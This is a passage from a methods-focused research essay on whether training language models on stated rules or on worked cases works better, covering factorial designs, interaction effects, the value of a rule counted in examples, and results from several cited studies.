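Most studies compare only two of the eight cells, articles with every token scored and chats with only the reply scored. Here those cells give 40% and 60%, an apparent 20-point advantage for demonstrations. Changing the articles from rules to cases lowers the score from 40% to 30%, moving the cases into chats raises it to 64%, and scoring only the replies lowers it to 60%. If the researcher changes the format first, the score rises from 40% to 46%, and changing the rules to cases then raises it to 64%. The total is the same in both orders, but the share due to content is −10 points in the first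 and +18 in the second, which a comparison of two cells cannot show.

Chance variation affects estimates of interactions more than estimates of main effects. Suppose that scores from repeated runs of the same cell have a standard deviation of 5 points. With one run per cell, the standard error is 3.5 points for a main effect and 7.1 for the interaction. The 28-point interaction is then unlikely to be chance, but the 4-point effect of content could easily be. Four runs per cell, or 32 runs in total, would halve both standard errors. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

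### What each view predicts

Each of the four views fits some patterns of results better than others.

| View | Pattern in its favour | Pattern against it |
|---|---|---|
| There are two kinds of text | Rules and cases differ in the same direction in documents and in chats | The difference disappears or reverses when the format changes |
| Every document is a demonstration of writing that document | The best text for each test is the one most like what the model has to write | Rules in documents beat cases in chats at computing in a chat |
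| A text's role depends on prior learning | The gap between rules and cases changes with the starting model | The gap is the same with and without practice in applying rules |
| Distance should replace the two kinds | Scores follow a distance chosen before training | Rules and cases at the same distance still give different scores |

The most likely result is that training on rules works best for stating the rule, and training on cases in chats works best for computing in a chat. This result would not help much in choosing between views, because people with different views would expect it. Someone who believes in two kinds of text would expect it because stating a rule and applying it are different tasks. Someone who thinks that models imitate documents, or who measures distance by wording, would expect it too.

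The test in a document is more informative. If models imitate documents, cases in documents should do best, because they look most like "Zibble(10) =". If content is what matters, the gap between rules and cases should be about the same as in the chat test. If both explanations are partly right, cases should lead in both tests, but by more when the training format matches the test's.

If distance is measured by wording, the graded view predicts nearly the same scores as imitation does, and this experiment may not separate the two. The rule is closest to the answer if distance is measured by inference steps, so the graded view then predicts that rules will do best at computing. Supporters of the graded view therefore have to name their measure in advance, or they could claim either result as support.

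To test whether prior learning matters, researchers would have to repeat all eight cells with a second starting model that had practised applying other rules. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, found the kind of change this view predicts, although their models received the rules or examples as input instead of training on them beforehand. They trained small networks on 6-by-6 puzzles like Sudoku, each with two to four extra rules, and gave the network a symbolic description of those rules, two solved puzzles, or no information about the rules.

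| Test puzzles | No information | Description | Two solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations of familiar rules | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| New rules, with every pair of components seen together in training | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| New rules, with some pairs never seen together | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

Another comparison kept the test puzzles the same and varied the training puzzles. When two groups of rules never appeared together in training, descriptions did 15 points worse than solved puzzles on tests that combined them. When about a fifth of the training puzzles combined the groups, descriptions did better than solved puzzles. The texts had not changed, so neither their content nor their format can explain the reversal.

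The table also shows why a control with no rule is necessary. Without it, the 34.6% score would look like partial success at using the description, even though the network did better with no description. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that networks which always received a correct description never learned to work out rules from the puzzle. Removing the description from half the training puzzles raised the score to 58.8%, which supports this. The networks had only about a million parameters and trained from scratch, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

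### How many cases equal one rule

Researchers can express the value of a rule as the number of cases that would produce the same score. To find that number, they keep the format and scoring fixed, train models on increasing numbers of cases per function, and see where the scores match that of a model trained on the rule. Suppose training on the rule gives a score of 40%, while 32 cases give 36% and 64 cases give 44%. Linear interpolation between the last two scores gives the rule a value of 48 cases.

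Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, used a similar method to compare two ways of fine-tuning a model to classify text, one with a prompt in ordinary language and the other with a generic output layer. Averaged over a range of accuracies, the prompt was worth about 3,500 training examples on a large task about whether one sentence follows from another, and about 280 on a smaller task of the same kind. On a task about word meanings, the figure was −424, meaning the model did better without the prompt.

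A count like this can include benefits unrelated to meaning. When Le Scao and Rush replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, the prompt was still worth about 3,350 examples on the large task. The rest of the prompt kept its meaning, so this result concerns only the answer words. A count for Zibble should likewise come with a count for the key words alone.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, define the value of a description in a prompt as the number of extra demonstrations needed to reach the same error without it. They calculated this value for an ideal predictor with five unknown numbers to learn. A very specific description was worth about 106 demonstrations if it certainly concerned the right task, but fewer than five if there was a 10% chance that it concerned another. When 100 demonstrations accompanied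 the unreliable description, it was worth about 84 further demonstrations, because the first 100 had shown whether it concerned the right task.

The count also depends on how a model uses what it reads. In a simpler task with a very specific description, the ideal value was about 35 demonstrations. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested got a third of that value. With reasoning, three, including Claude Opus 4.6, got all of it. For Qwen3.5 9B the count was undefined, because adding demonstrations stopped helping before its error fell to the level it reached with the description.

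These experiments put the description in the prompt, but the same difficulty arises in training. An ideal reader who knows that Zibble multiplies by one whole number and adds another needs exactly two cases to work out the rule, while no finite number is enough for a reader who knows nothing about the function. Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on roughly 2,500 examples per function, and it still had trouble writing definitions for the more complicated functions of this type.

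Earlier training can change how much a model learns from both rules and cases. Cook and colleagues found that one instruction could match up to 100 examples, but only in a model that had already practised turning other instructions into outputs. If such practice raised the score from Zibble's rule to 80% while the scores from cases levelled off at 70%, no number of cases would equal the rule. A researcher who reports an exchange rate must therefore also report the starting model and its earlier training.
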